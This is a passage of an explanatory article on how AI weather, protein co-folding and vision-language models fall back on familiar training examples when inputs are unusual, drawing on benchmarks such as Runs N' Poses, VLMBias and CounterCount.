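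The replies also test a different kind of novelty. They use records at individual places, and a global model may have seen similar weather elsewhere. Removing strong tropical cyclones in every ocean from the training data leaves no similar storms to learn from. Heat may still behave differently from cyclones, because heatwaves of different strengths may share more of their physics. Settling this would take a removal test on heatwaves with a probabilistic model. Wessel and colleagues themselves recommend removal experiments to find out how much forecasts of extremes rely on similar events in training.

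### Cyclone winds in newer models

Probabilistic models with strong cyclones in their training data still predict winds that are too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares two such models, FGN and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on cyclones in 2025. FGN gave the actual path a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both models also located the strongest winds more accurately. But they underestimated peak wind speed at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%.

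Averaging between possible futures is an unlikely cause, because the researchers took the highest wind in each forecast before calculating the mean. The benchmark includes only storms that became hurricanes, which would make even a good ensemble look too weak on average. But the same selection applied to the physics-based ensemble, which did not show the same bias.

Another possible explanation is the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and both AI models were trained on it before their developers fine-tuned them on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds. Even after fine-tuning, the distribution of their storm intensities remained closer to ERA5's, so the models may be reproducing the weak storms they first learned from. The researchers caution that this resemblance doesn't prove the early training data caused the bias, and the benchmark includes no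 models retrained without those data.

FGN and GenCast had learned how wind and pressure vary together. The researchers ranked the storms by wind and by pressure and compared the two rankings, which removes any overall bias in strength. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis.

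## Protein models that repeat binding poses from their training data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. A ligand is a smaller molecule that attaches to the protein, usually in a hollow called the binding pocket. Many drugs are ligands that block the protein's natural partner by occupying the pocket. The pose is the ligand's exact position, orientation and shape in the pocket. Chemists use it to see which atoms touch the protein, which helps them decide how to improve a drug candidate.

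Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. The user enters the protein's sequence of residues and the ligand's chemical structure, and the model returns coordinates for every atom. It starts from random positions and refines them in many small steps, so repeated runs can give different answers. Its training examples come mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures.

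Anchoring in these models would mean placing a new ligand the way one in the archive binds, even when the new ligand binds differently. Retraining the models without certain examples, as in the hurricane experiment, would be expensive. Researchers have instead compared accuracy with similarity to the training data, built a program that copies known poses, and altered familiar proteins.

### Accuracy and similarity

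Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which have very similar designs and were trained on structures released by 30 September 2021. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released between then and January 2025. Each model produced 25 structures per complex, and the main results use its top-ranked structure.

A prediction had to meet two conditions to count as a success. The ligand's root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from its true pose had to be below 2 Å, where an ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond. For $n$ atoms with predicted positions $p_k$ and true positions $q_k$,

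$$\text{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}|p_k-q_k|^2}$$

If half of a ligand's atoms are exactly right and the other half are 4 Å from their true positions, the RMSD is 2.8 Å and the prediction fails. To pass, a prediction also had to closely match the true distances between ligand atoms and protein atoms. About 8% of predictions met the RMSD condition but failed this one, typically because the model placed the ligand correctly but built the pocket around it wrongly.

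The similarity score multiplies two fractions. The first, pocket coverage, is the share of residues around the test ligand that line up with residues around a training ligand. The second measures how much the two ligands, in their bound shapes, overlap in volume and chemical features. If the ligands overlap by 0.9 but only half of the pocket lines up, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 on a scale of 100. Each test complex's final score is its highest against any training complex.

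All four models succeeded more often on complexes with higher scores, and AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead of the others. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) later reported that AlphaFold 3 got 26 of 90 ligands right in the least familiar group, with scores of up to 20. The trend remained when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each cluster of similar ones. The largest cluster, with 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme, could otherwise have skewed the results. The trend also remained when they chose the best of each model's 25 predictions by comparing them with the true structure. This means that for many unfamiliar complexes, none of the model's predictions had the correct pose.

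### Transplanting the nearest ligand

The copying baseline by Škrinjar and colleagues models the new protein on the training complex with the highest similarity score. It then finds the largest piece of chemical structure the two ligands share, generates 25 possible shapes of the new ligand, and pins the shared piece to its position in the training complex. Finally, a short optimisation moves atoms that collide.

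On familiar complexes, the transplant program came close to AlphaFold 3 by RMSD. It came less close on the stricter criterion because the optimisation tends to disturb the distances between ligand and protein. The researchers used the true answer to pick the best of 25 poses for both methods and to choose the transplant program's training complex.

The other controls used docking, an older method that searches for a pose with a low estimated energy in a protein whose shape the user supplies. The table compares them on 727 complexes, each with one protein and one ligand of a kind uncommon in the training data.

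| Method | Protein shape | Location of the pocket | Success on less familiar complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Its own prediction | Its own prediction | Falls |
| Ligand transplant | Modelled on the nearest training complex | Copied from that complex | Falls |
| Docking into the true structure | True shape with the ligand bound | True location | Roughly constant |
| Docking into AlphaFold 3's protein | AlphaFold 3's prediction | AlphaFold 3's prediction | Falls |
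| Docking into AlphaFold 3's protein, with help | AlphaFold 3's prediction | True location | Falls, but does better where AlphaFold 3 chose the wrong pocket |

Docking into the true structure works about as well for unfamiliar ligands as for familiar ones, which suggests that unfamiliar ligands are not physically harder to fit. But a pocket often changes shape as a ligand enters, and the true structure already includes that change, so docking into it skips a hard part of the task. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the pocket's shape was the main obstacle when they docked into the protein structures AlphaFold 3 predicted. If unfamiliar pockets also tend to change shape more, that could explain some of AlphaFold 3's decline.

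### Why ordinary tests missed the problem

AlphaFold 3 had looked far better on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark. It placed about 81% of the ligands within 2 Å, compared with 38% for the best earlier method that was not given the binding pocket (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). But Škrinjar and colleagues calculate that 87% of PoseBusters complexes have a similarity score above 50.

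Suppose a model gets 85% of familiar complexes right and 30% of unfamiliar ones. On a test in which 87% of the complexes are familiar, it scores 0.87 × 85 + 0.13 × 30, or about 78%. If it failed on every unfamiliar complex, it would still score 74%, so the average depends very little on how well the model handles unfamiliar complexes.

Testing on structures released after the training cutoff doesn't solve this, because scientists keep studying the same proteins with related ligands. Three quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses also score above 50, but the benchmark is useful because it reports results separately for each level of similarity.

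Developers had tried to exclude near-copies. For AlphaFold 3's validation, they set limits of 40% on the share of identical residues between proteins and 85% on a standard measure of chemical similarity between ligands. But proteins below the 40% limit can still have the same fold and hold a ligand in the same way, and chemically dissimilar ligands can take nearly the same pose, so the filters let through both kinds of resemblance.

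### Whether the wrong poses resemble old ones

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* tests whether the wrong poses predicted by Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, are copies of training examples. It samples the model's predictions thoroughly and scores each pose by its similarity to training ligands. In one complex, every group of poses lay 20 to 28 Å from the true position, and all of them resembled training ligands several times more closely than the true pose did, as expected if the model anchors on its training examples.

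In a second complex, the model gave the correct pose 74% of the time, although that pose was far from any in the training data. In a third, the true pose was very similar to a training pose, so nobody could tell whether the model had copied a correct answer or worked it out. Three hand-picked complexes can't show how common each pattern is, but the second shows that the model can be right even when the correct pose is unlike those it was trained on.

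The same study found a bias towards crystal-like shapes in the proteins themselves. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gave the unfolded state a probability of 0.0025%. However, for a bacterial protein called EF-Tu, the model generated a half-open shape between two known ones. Nothing like it was in the training data, so it is hard to describe as recall of a stored structure, and one of two energy calculations supported it as a stable intermediate.

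### Rebuilding the pocket

Masters and colleagues tested four models, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, on edited inputs. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in the binding pocket. The researchers changed the 11 residues in contact with ATP and used each model to predict the complex again.

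In one version, the researchers changed all 11 residues to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that had held the ligand. In another, they changed them to phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling rings should fill the pocket. In the last, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity, such as a large non-polar residue in place of a small polar one.

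They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would remain bound.

| Pocket | Simulated share of time bound | Predictions by the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | ATP in its true pose, or close to it |
| All glycine | 42% | Largely the same pose |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Biased towards the old pocket, with ATP entirely inside it for two models |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | ATP still in the old pocket, with little change of pose |

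The glycine result is weaker evidence than the other two, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone in the emptied pocket. It stayed there 42% of the time in the simulations, so predicting that it stays is reasonable. The predictions in the other two cases are much harder to defend. In several of the predicted structures, atoms of the ligand and the protein overlapped, which is physically impossible.

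CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on a complex that was not: another enzyme, MEK1, with an inhibitor. Three of the four models kept nearly the same pose through all three changes. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had failed to find the correct pose even in the original pocket. The MEK1 complex had a similarity score of 46, so it was new to the models but not especially unfamiliar.

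To test how general the behaviour was, Masters and colleagues altered the binding pockets of 285 complexes from an older benchmark and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly stayed in place after each kind of change. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% were within 2 Å of the true pose for the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% were still that close to it for the altered proteins.

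The researchers also edited ligands. In the simulations, glucose stayed in the pocket of a sugar-processing enzyme 91% of the time. Adding one methyl group, a small cluster of carbon and hydrogen, lowered this to 81%, adding a second lowered it to 6%, and with three or more the sugar never stayed. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually as methyl groups were added, while Boltz-1 left even the most altered version near the original site. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group. The researchers treat this as the expected response, but in their own simulations the sugar with one methyl group usually stayed bound, so Chai-1 moved it out too early.

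Researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, so the binding pocket should have repelled the new molecule. Once the molecule carried three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted it partly out of place, but the other two models hardly moved it. Some models therefore respond to charge and crowding, but often too weakly to overcome the binding pose familiar from their training data.

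The models' input may be part of the cause. Before predicting a structure, most of them search databases for related proteins and align their sequences with the new one, because residues that change together in evolution help predict the fold. When only a few residues are altered, the search probably returns the same relatives as before, so much of the input still describes the original protein. Masters and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it separately. It would make the error easier to understand, but the models would still be giving too much weight to the overall resemblance and too little to the altered pocket.

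### A model that can't say nothing binds

One reasonable objection to the pocket tests is that a co-folding model must return coordinates for every molecule in its input and cannot report that they do not bind. Its training structures also show the molecules together. If a user enters ATP and a protein that no longer binds it, every pose is wrong in a sense, and the old pocket may be no worse a guess than any other.

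I think this weakens the claim that leaving the ligand in the pocket proves the model fails at physics. It doesn't justify the overlapping atoms, though, and the model could have placed the ligand elsewhere on the protein's surface. It could also have assigned a lower confidence score, but many unchanged poses kept high scores.

In ordinary use, too, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a molecule binds. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) examined whether each method could rank molecules that bind above those that don't. They used molecules that earlier docking searches had suggested for three proteins and that chemists had then tested in the laboratory. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

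| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength | Docking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.46 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |

AlphaFold 3's developers didn't design its confidence score for this task, and the score was close to useless. Boltz-2, which has a separate output for binding strength, did much better. Docking had some advantage because it had been used to select the candidates.

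However, a dedicated output may not remove the dependence on training examples. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* compared how well Boltz-2 picked out binders for several proteins. The model did better on proteins whose binders shared more of their structure with molecules in a database that supplied much of its training data.

### Ligands that bind somewhere else

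The objection doesn't apply when experiments have shown where a ligand binds. G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), which carry signals across cell membranes, provide many such cases. Most of their known ligands bind in the orthosteric pocket, where the body's own signalling molecule binds. Others, called allosteric ligands, bind elsewhere.

In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 human GPCR structures. They chose receptors from families with no structure released before the training cutoff. The model predicted the membrane-spanning part of the receptors well, but its highest-ranked ligand pose was within 2.5 Å of the true pose in only 37% of cases. It often put allosteric ligands in the orthosteric pocket.

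*Pearl* (2025) reports the same kind of mistake in the newer model it introduces and in Boltz-2. Both models put inhibitors of a stress-hormone receptor and of the main coronavirus protease into pockets that ligands occupy more often in the training data. A correct binding site existed in each case, so the models weren't merely forced to place a molecule that doesn't bind.

The model's confidence scores were more useful for the GPCRs than for the altered pockets. The wrongly placed allosteric ligands consistently scored below 0.80 on the model's estimate of how well protein and ligand fit together, while more than 75% of all poses scoring above 0.95 were correct. A user could therefore have caught many of these errors by rejecting low-scoring poses, but would also have rejected a good number of correct ones.

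Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and similarity to the training data for GPCRs, but I don't think this contradicts the steeper curve on the broader Runs N' Poses benchmark. They measured the similarity of receptor sequences and of ligand structures separately, whereas the Runs N' Poses score is based on whether a similar pose has occurred in a similar pocket. They had also removed the most familiar receptor families in advance, which left less variation in similarity and made a trend harder to detect. Their result is a reason not to use sequence or chemical similarity to decide whether to trust a prediction.

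Existing physical methods could repair about half of the wrong poses in cases where Boltz had found roughly the right pocket. The researchers used docking on 84 such cases, followed where necessary by a method that lets the protein move. In 45 of them, at least one of the five top-ranked poses was correct. Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells this software, and they used the true structures to set aside the cases with the wrong pocket.

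### More structures from the same archive

Boltz-2's training data includes structures released up to June 2023, nearly two years after Boltz-1's cutoff. The later cutoff added more than 25,000 entries. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on complexes newer than both cutoffs, and measured how similar each complex was to each model's own training data. The extra structures moved more complexes into the familiar groups, but Boltz-2 was not clearly better than Boltz-1 on those that remained unfamiliar.

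The GPCR comparison gives the same impression. Boltz-2's later cutoff put 73 of the 253 structures into its training data, and its improvement was mostly on those. The models did not differ significantly on the other 180. This resembles a removal test, except that the developers added examples instead of removing them, and they also changed other things about the model. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports a similar pattern for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Boltz-2 led on complexes that overlapped with its training data but not on an independent set.

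New data can still make a model more useful, since a complex that was unfamiliar last year may now have a close relative in the archive. But these comparisons don't show that the model has become better at predicting complexes that have no close relative there.

Variety in the training data may matter more than the number of structures. Škrinjar and colleagues counted how often a close chemical relative of each test ligand appeared in the training data, regardless of the protein. Models did better on ligands with more than 100 such appearances, even when the particular pose and pocket were unfamiliar. These common ligands include relatives of amino acids, of the building blocks of DNA, and of helper molecules that many enzymes use. They accounted for most of the successes in the least familiar groups, and excluding them brought the similarity curve closer to a straight line.

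Seeing a ligand often in training seems to help models place it in new natural pockets, plausibly because they can learn what its many known pockets have in common. A typical drug-like molecule appears in few pockets, so a model has little basis for separating the ligand's general preferences from one particular pose. But frequent exposure doesn't make the models reliably sensitive to damage in a known pocket. ATP is one of the most common ligands, and the models still placed it in CDK2's ruined pocket.

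### New ligands in a familiar pocket

The most encouraging evidence from publicly available models comes from tests on Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein and a possible target for antiviral drugs. Kim and colleagues had determined but not published the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, so the models could not have trained on them. The team scored the models' predictions for 489 of the ligands, excluding those whose experimental data were too unclear.

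AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. Docking placed 40%, even though it used an experimental structure of the protein. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on ligands chemically unlike any earlier Mac1 ligand as on similar ones, and it placed some very dissimilar ligands within 1 Å.

That is real generalisation to new molecules, but the pocket was very familiar. As many as 326 earlier Mac1 ligands from the same laboratory's work were public before the models' training cutoffs, and the new ones belong mainly to four chemical families that make many of the same contacts. Molecules with different chemical structures can fill the same part of a pocket in the same way, so comparing their chemistry can miss this resemblance. *MIRAGE* is consistent with this for predictions of binding strength. Within unfamiliar protein families, the model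 it tested was, if anything, more accurate on unfamiliar ligands than on familiar ones.

The models did worse when the protein had to change shape. In 20 complexes, a loop of Mac1 swings about 8 Å outwards, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these open shapes. In another 19, the backbone twists near the ligand. AlphaFold 3 predicted the twist in 4 of those, and wrongly predicted it in 8 other complexes. It frequently placed the ligand correctly in a protein of the wrong shape. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned patterns of contact more than the underlying physics, although they note that crystal packing may have helped stabilise some of the unusual shapes.

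These are good results for a chemist improving a series of ligands for one well-studied protein. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would perform on a protein with no known structure showing a ligand in its pocket.

### IsoDDE and the least familiar complexes

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives figures from the company's technical report, in which IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses and AlphaFold 3 on 23.3%. AlphaFold 3's figure differs from the 26 of 90 above because the two comparisons used different sets of complexes.

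One of the examples is a ligand that binds where two copies of an immune-system protein meet. The pocket is cryptic, or hidden until the ligand opens it, and AlphaFold 3 missed the same kind of protein change in Mac1. AlphaFold 3 also failed on this complex, but IsoDDE got it right even though the complex's similarity score was in the lowest group. With a score that low, a program that transplants the nearest ligand would have little to work from.

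IsoDDE's result makes it hard to argue that the steep decline is unavoidable for models of this kind. Isomorphic has kept the system private and published few details of its design, so outsiders don't know what caused the improvement. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* quotes Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals, who pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders can't judge how much extra data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because Corso's team is finding improvements with public data.

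How to interpret the 50% depends on whether the model also trained on private structures that resemble the test complexes. The benchmark measures similarity against public structures, so such training would make the complexes more familiar to the model than their similarity scores suggest. Without it, the gain would be strong evidence of better generalisation.

By September 2026, open models had not matched AlphaFold 3 on their own. On the 90 least familiar ligands, where AlphaFold 3 got 26 right, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* reports 25 correct for ESMFold2, 19 for Protenix and 14 for OpenDDE. Adding the paper's method raised these to 26, 23 and 22. ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 differ by at most one ligand, so they are effectively level, and both still fail on more than two thirds of these cases.

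## Vision-language models that miscount altered pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. In a common design, a vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model generates an answer from the converted patches and the question. Developers usually train the language model on text first, so it has already learned that dogs have four legs and the American flag has fifty stars.

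A model asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has can use the patches that show the legs, or it can recognise a dog and answer "four". Both methods work for ordinary photographs, so training on them does little to teach the model to count. The methods give different answers only for a dog with an unusual number of legs. Researchers make pictures of such dogs for edited-input tests, much as Masters and colleagues rebuilt a protein's binding pocket.

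### Seven kinds of altered picture

The VLMBias test by Vo and colleagues has 1,392 altered and comparison pictures, including copies in three sizes. For the animals, an OpenAI model listed 100 well-known species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers kept the 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible. They also used image generators for the logos and wrote programs to draw everything else. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

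The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average results on the main test.

| Domain | Alteration | Right answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird or a fifth on a mammal | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | A changed element, such as a fourth stripe on an Adidas-like shoe | 6% | 93% |
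| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced in the starting position | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Half unaltered, half changed so that the right answer reverses | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern around it | 22% | 43% |

Averaged over the seven domains, the models were right 17.05% of the time and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. But two of the domains, illusions and grids, don't measure anchoring on familiar numbers. The illusion questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%. The grids were newly invented, so the models can't have learned the number in a cell from training. More than half of the wrong answers about grids matched the pattern of the surrounding cells, which shows the influence of the rest of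 the picture. In the other five domains, the models were right 9% of the time and gave the familiar number 87% of the time.

The models still tend to give the well-known answer to illusions when results for the classic and altered versions are separated. In the classic Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, while in the altered version they really are unequal. Across all the illusions, the models averaged 78% on the classic versions and 24% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, with 43% on the classic versions and 66% on the altered ones.

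Showing the original and altered animals side by side didn't help much. When asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time.

### Whether the models simply count badly

Perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't prove that a model can count, because the familiar number is the right answer there. Nearly all the wrong answers about animals were the familiar number, which is better evidence of how the models reached their answers.

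People could usually count correctly in the altered pictures when they had enough time. Vo and colleagues showed pictures of animals to 78 volunteers for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. After the shortest glimpse of an altered animal, the volunteers were right 50% of the time and gave the familiar number only 34% of the time. After the longest, they were right 94% of the time. Tripling the width of the pictures raised the models' accuracy by only about three points, so lack of detail doesn't explain the models' failure either.

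Some smaller models can count the extra legs. Moondream and two versions of Molmo were trained to point to objects by giving their coordinates. They averaged 56% on the altered animals, and the larger Molmo reached 90% when it pointed. It didn't point every time, and the pictures where it did may have been easier. But Moondream, which has only two billion parameters, always pointed in the counting tasks and got 74% of the animals right.

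However, another experiment suggests that at least one of the general-purpose models also counts badly. o4-mini was shown labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and told that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its share of familiar answers fell from 97% to 13%, but only 8% of its answers were right, and the remaining 79% were other wrong numbers. The same help raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%, although the five-legged example may have encouraged it to guess "five".

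Current models count ordinary objects well. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. If these models still miscount the legs of a five-legged dog, a general inability to count is less likely to be the reason than it was for o4-mini.

### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues tested whether the backgrounds prompted the familiar answers. They removed the backgrounds from the photographs, and removed or substantially changed those in the drawn pictures. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

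When the object was cut out of its surroundings, the models gave the familiar number less often. About half of those answers became right, and the rest became other mistakes, which rose from 7% to 27% of all answers. This supports both explanations, since the surroundings had pulled many answers towards the familiar number, but the models often miscounted without them too. Cutting out the object also removes clutter, which may have made counting easier and produced part of the gain.

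Models counted less accurately when text named the subject of the picture. Writing the name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, including the name in the question lowered it by 4.8 points. The largest drop was on chess pieces, where o4-mini fell from 44% to 16%.

### Longer reasoning

Vo and colleagues compared accuracy with the length of the reasoning that o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 4 generate before they answer. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell. The share of familiar answers kept falling, so the additional errors after the peak were other wrong numbers.

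Vo and colleagues attribute the later decline to overthinking. But the models determined the length of their own reasoning, and they may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. The decline is a correlation, so it doesn't show that less reasoning would have improved a given answer. At the other extreme, o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions.

Tools for cropping and enlarging pictures helped o4-mini, but it used them on only 30% of the questions. It answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% overall. Even with the tools, it counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 8% of the time. Simple instructions made little difference to the five main models. Telling them to rely only on what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to check their answer raised it by 2.7.

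### CounterCount

The boards and flags in VLMBias can require counting a dozen or more items, which makes it harder to tell anchoring from poor counting. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the numbers small. Each of its 554 pairs of pictures has an ordinary version and one in which the number of a single part has changed, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The researchers made the pairs with a Google image generator and checked each one by hand.

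They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions with four possible answers. They switched reasoning off in the main test. Twenty-five people also answered each question, and their majority answer counted as the human result.

| | Ordinary pictures, right | Altered pictures, right | Altered pictures, familiar number | Altered pictures, other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
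| People | 98.9% | 97.5% | – | – |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% | 11.4% |

The familiar number accounts for 77% of the models' errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly among the three wrong options. The result doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format, because accuracy on altered pictures was 46.8% when the models had to give the number without any options.

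Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma 4 31B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

Accuracy on altered pictures also depended on how much there was to count. It was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall as the count rose, which suggests that the models often answered questions about them without counting.

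The models also missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the familiar number for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added. This may be because a missing leg leaves only a gap, without the visible evidence of an extra tail.

The models gave the familiar number for 73% of altered pictures of insects and other crawling creatures, but only 9% of altered pictures of buildings. One possible reason is that real buildings vary. A cottage with three chimneys is unusual but plausible, so the link between cottages and one chimney is probably weaker in the training data than the link between insects and six legs. But insects also tend to have more parts to count, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

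It is unclear whether larger models are more prone to the error. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the familiar answer more often than the smaller ones. In CounterCount, larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, except in the Gemma 3 family.

### What triggers the familiar answer

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in the questions with general ones, such as "animal" instead of "parrot", and the results barely changed. Naming the subject lowered accuracy in VLMBias, but mostly on the chess pieces and flags, and accuracy on the altered animals was already too low to fall much further, so the two results may not conflict. A picture of an animal is apparently enough on its own to prompt the familiar number.

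The researchers then blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, and the share of familiar answers fell by 4.8 points. The effect is much smaller than that of removing the background in VLMBias, perhaps because the parts left sharp, such as a bird's legs, can still reveal the subject. The two tests also used different pictures and models, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

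Warning the models that some pictures had been altered also raised their accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The warning left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 97.8%. Switching on reasoning in four of the models raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points. None of these changes came close to closing the 42-point gap in accuracy between ordinary and altered pictures.

### Evidence from inside the models

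A wrong answer could mean that the vision encoder never captured the extra leg, or that the language model failed to use that information. To find out which, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using the internal activity of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision.

| Source of the answer | Animals, 4 or 5 legs | Plain rectangles, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
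| Classifier on the vision encoder's output | 95% | 99% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89% | 100% |
| The complete model's own answer | 50% | 66% |

The complete model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals, although a classifier could separate the two groups using activity in the model's last layer. This suggests that most of the information reached the language model but had little effect on its answers.

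Still, the classifier had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, and the five-legged animals had gone through an extra editing step, so it may have learned traces of the editing as well as the number of legs. The rectangles are a useful control because they have no familiar number. The complete model did better on them than on the animals, but its 66% was far below the classifier's score, so prior knowledge can't be the only reason this model fails to use visual information.

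Relying on prior knowledge can also be reasonable when the visual evidence is uncertain. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and the encoder's evidence is right 95% of the time, which gives odds of about 20 to 1. Even if the evidence points to five legs, the odds are still about 500 to 1 that the picture shows four. "Four" is then the best guess for ordinary pictures, although it fails the test. But a model told to expect altered pictures should give the visual evidence much more weight, and the warning in CounterCount helped only slightly, which weakens this defence.

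Alzahrani and colleagues looked for the cause of the miscounts in the models' attention. Attention determines how much each patch of the picture and each earlier word contributes when a model generates a word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the patches showing the parts to be counted received 35% more attention before right answers than before wrong ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 20%.

To test whether attention affects the answer, the researchers increased it directly. If $z_j$ is the score the model gives to item $j$, the adjusted attention is

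$$A_j=\frac{\alpha_j e^{z_j}}{\sum_k \alpha_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is 2 or 3 for the patches to be counted and 1 for everything else. For example, if those patches originally received 10% of the attention, a factor of 3 raises their share to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. In some versions, the researchers also set $\alpha_j$ to zero for the rest of the picture. They applied the change only to the parts of the attention mechanism that already favoured the relevant region most.

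Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models, and the share of familiar answers fell by 4.0 points. The adjustment added no information to the picture, so the models must have been underusing information they already had. But the gain is small, and even that estimate is optimistic because it uses the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention to the relevant patches explains only a modest part of the failure, at least as far as this adjustment can correct it.

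Vo and colleagues attribute the familiar numbers largely to text. But the models also trained on pictures of ordinary animals and logos, and only a test that removes one of these sources from the training data could separate their effects.

### How much newer models have improved

The error has shrunk considerably but persists. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 on VLMBias, and it scored 30.7%. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page give more recent results for the company's Seed models and others.

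| Model | Accuracy on VLMBias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026 version | 80.6% |

The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially large. Some of the progress may come from training on altered pictures, since the VLMBias images are public. The scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models, so they don't show how well the strongest current models do on this test.

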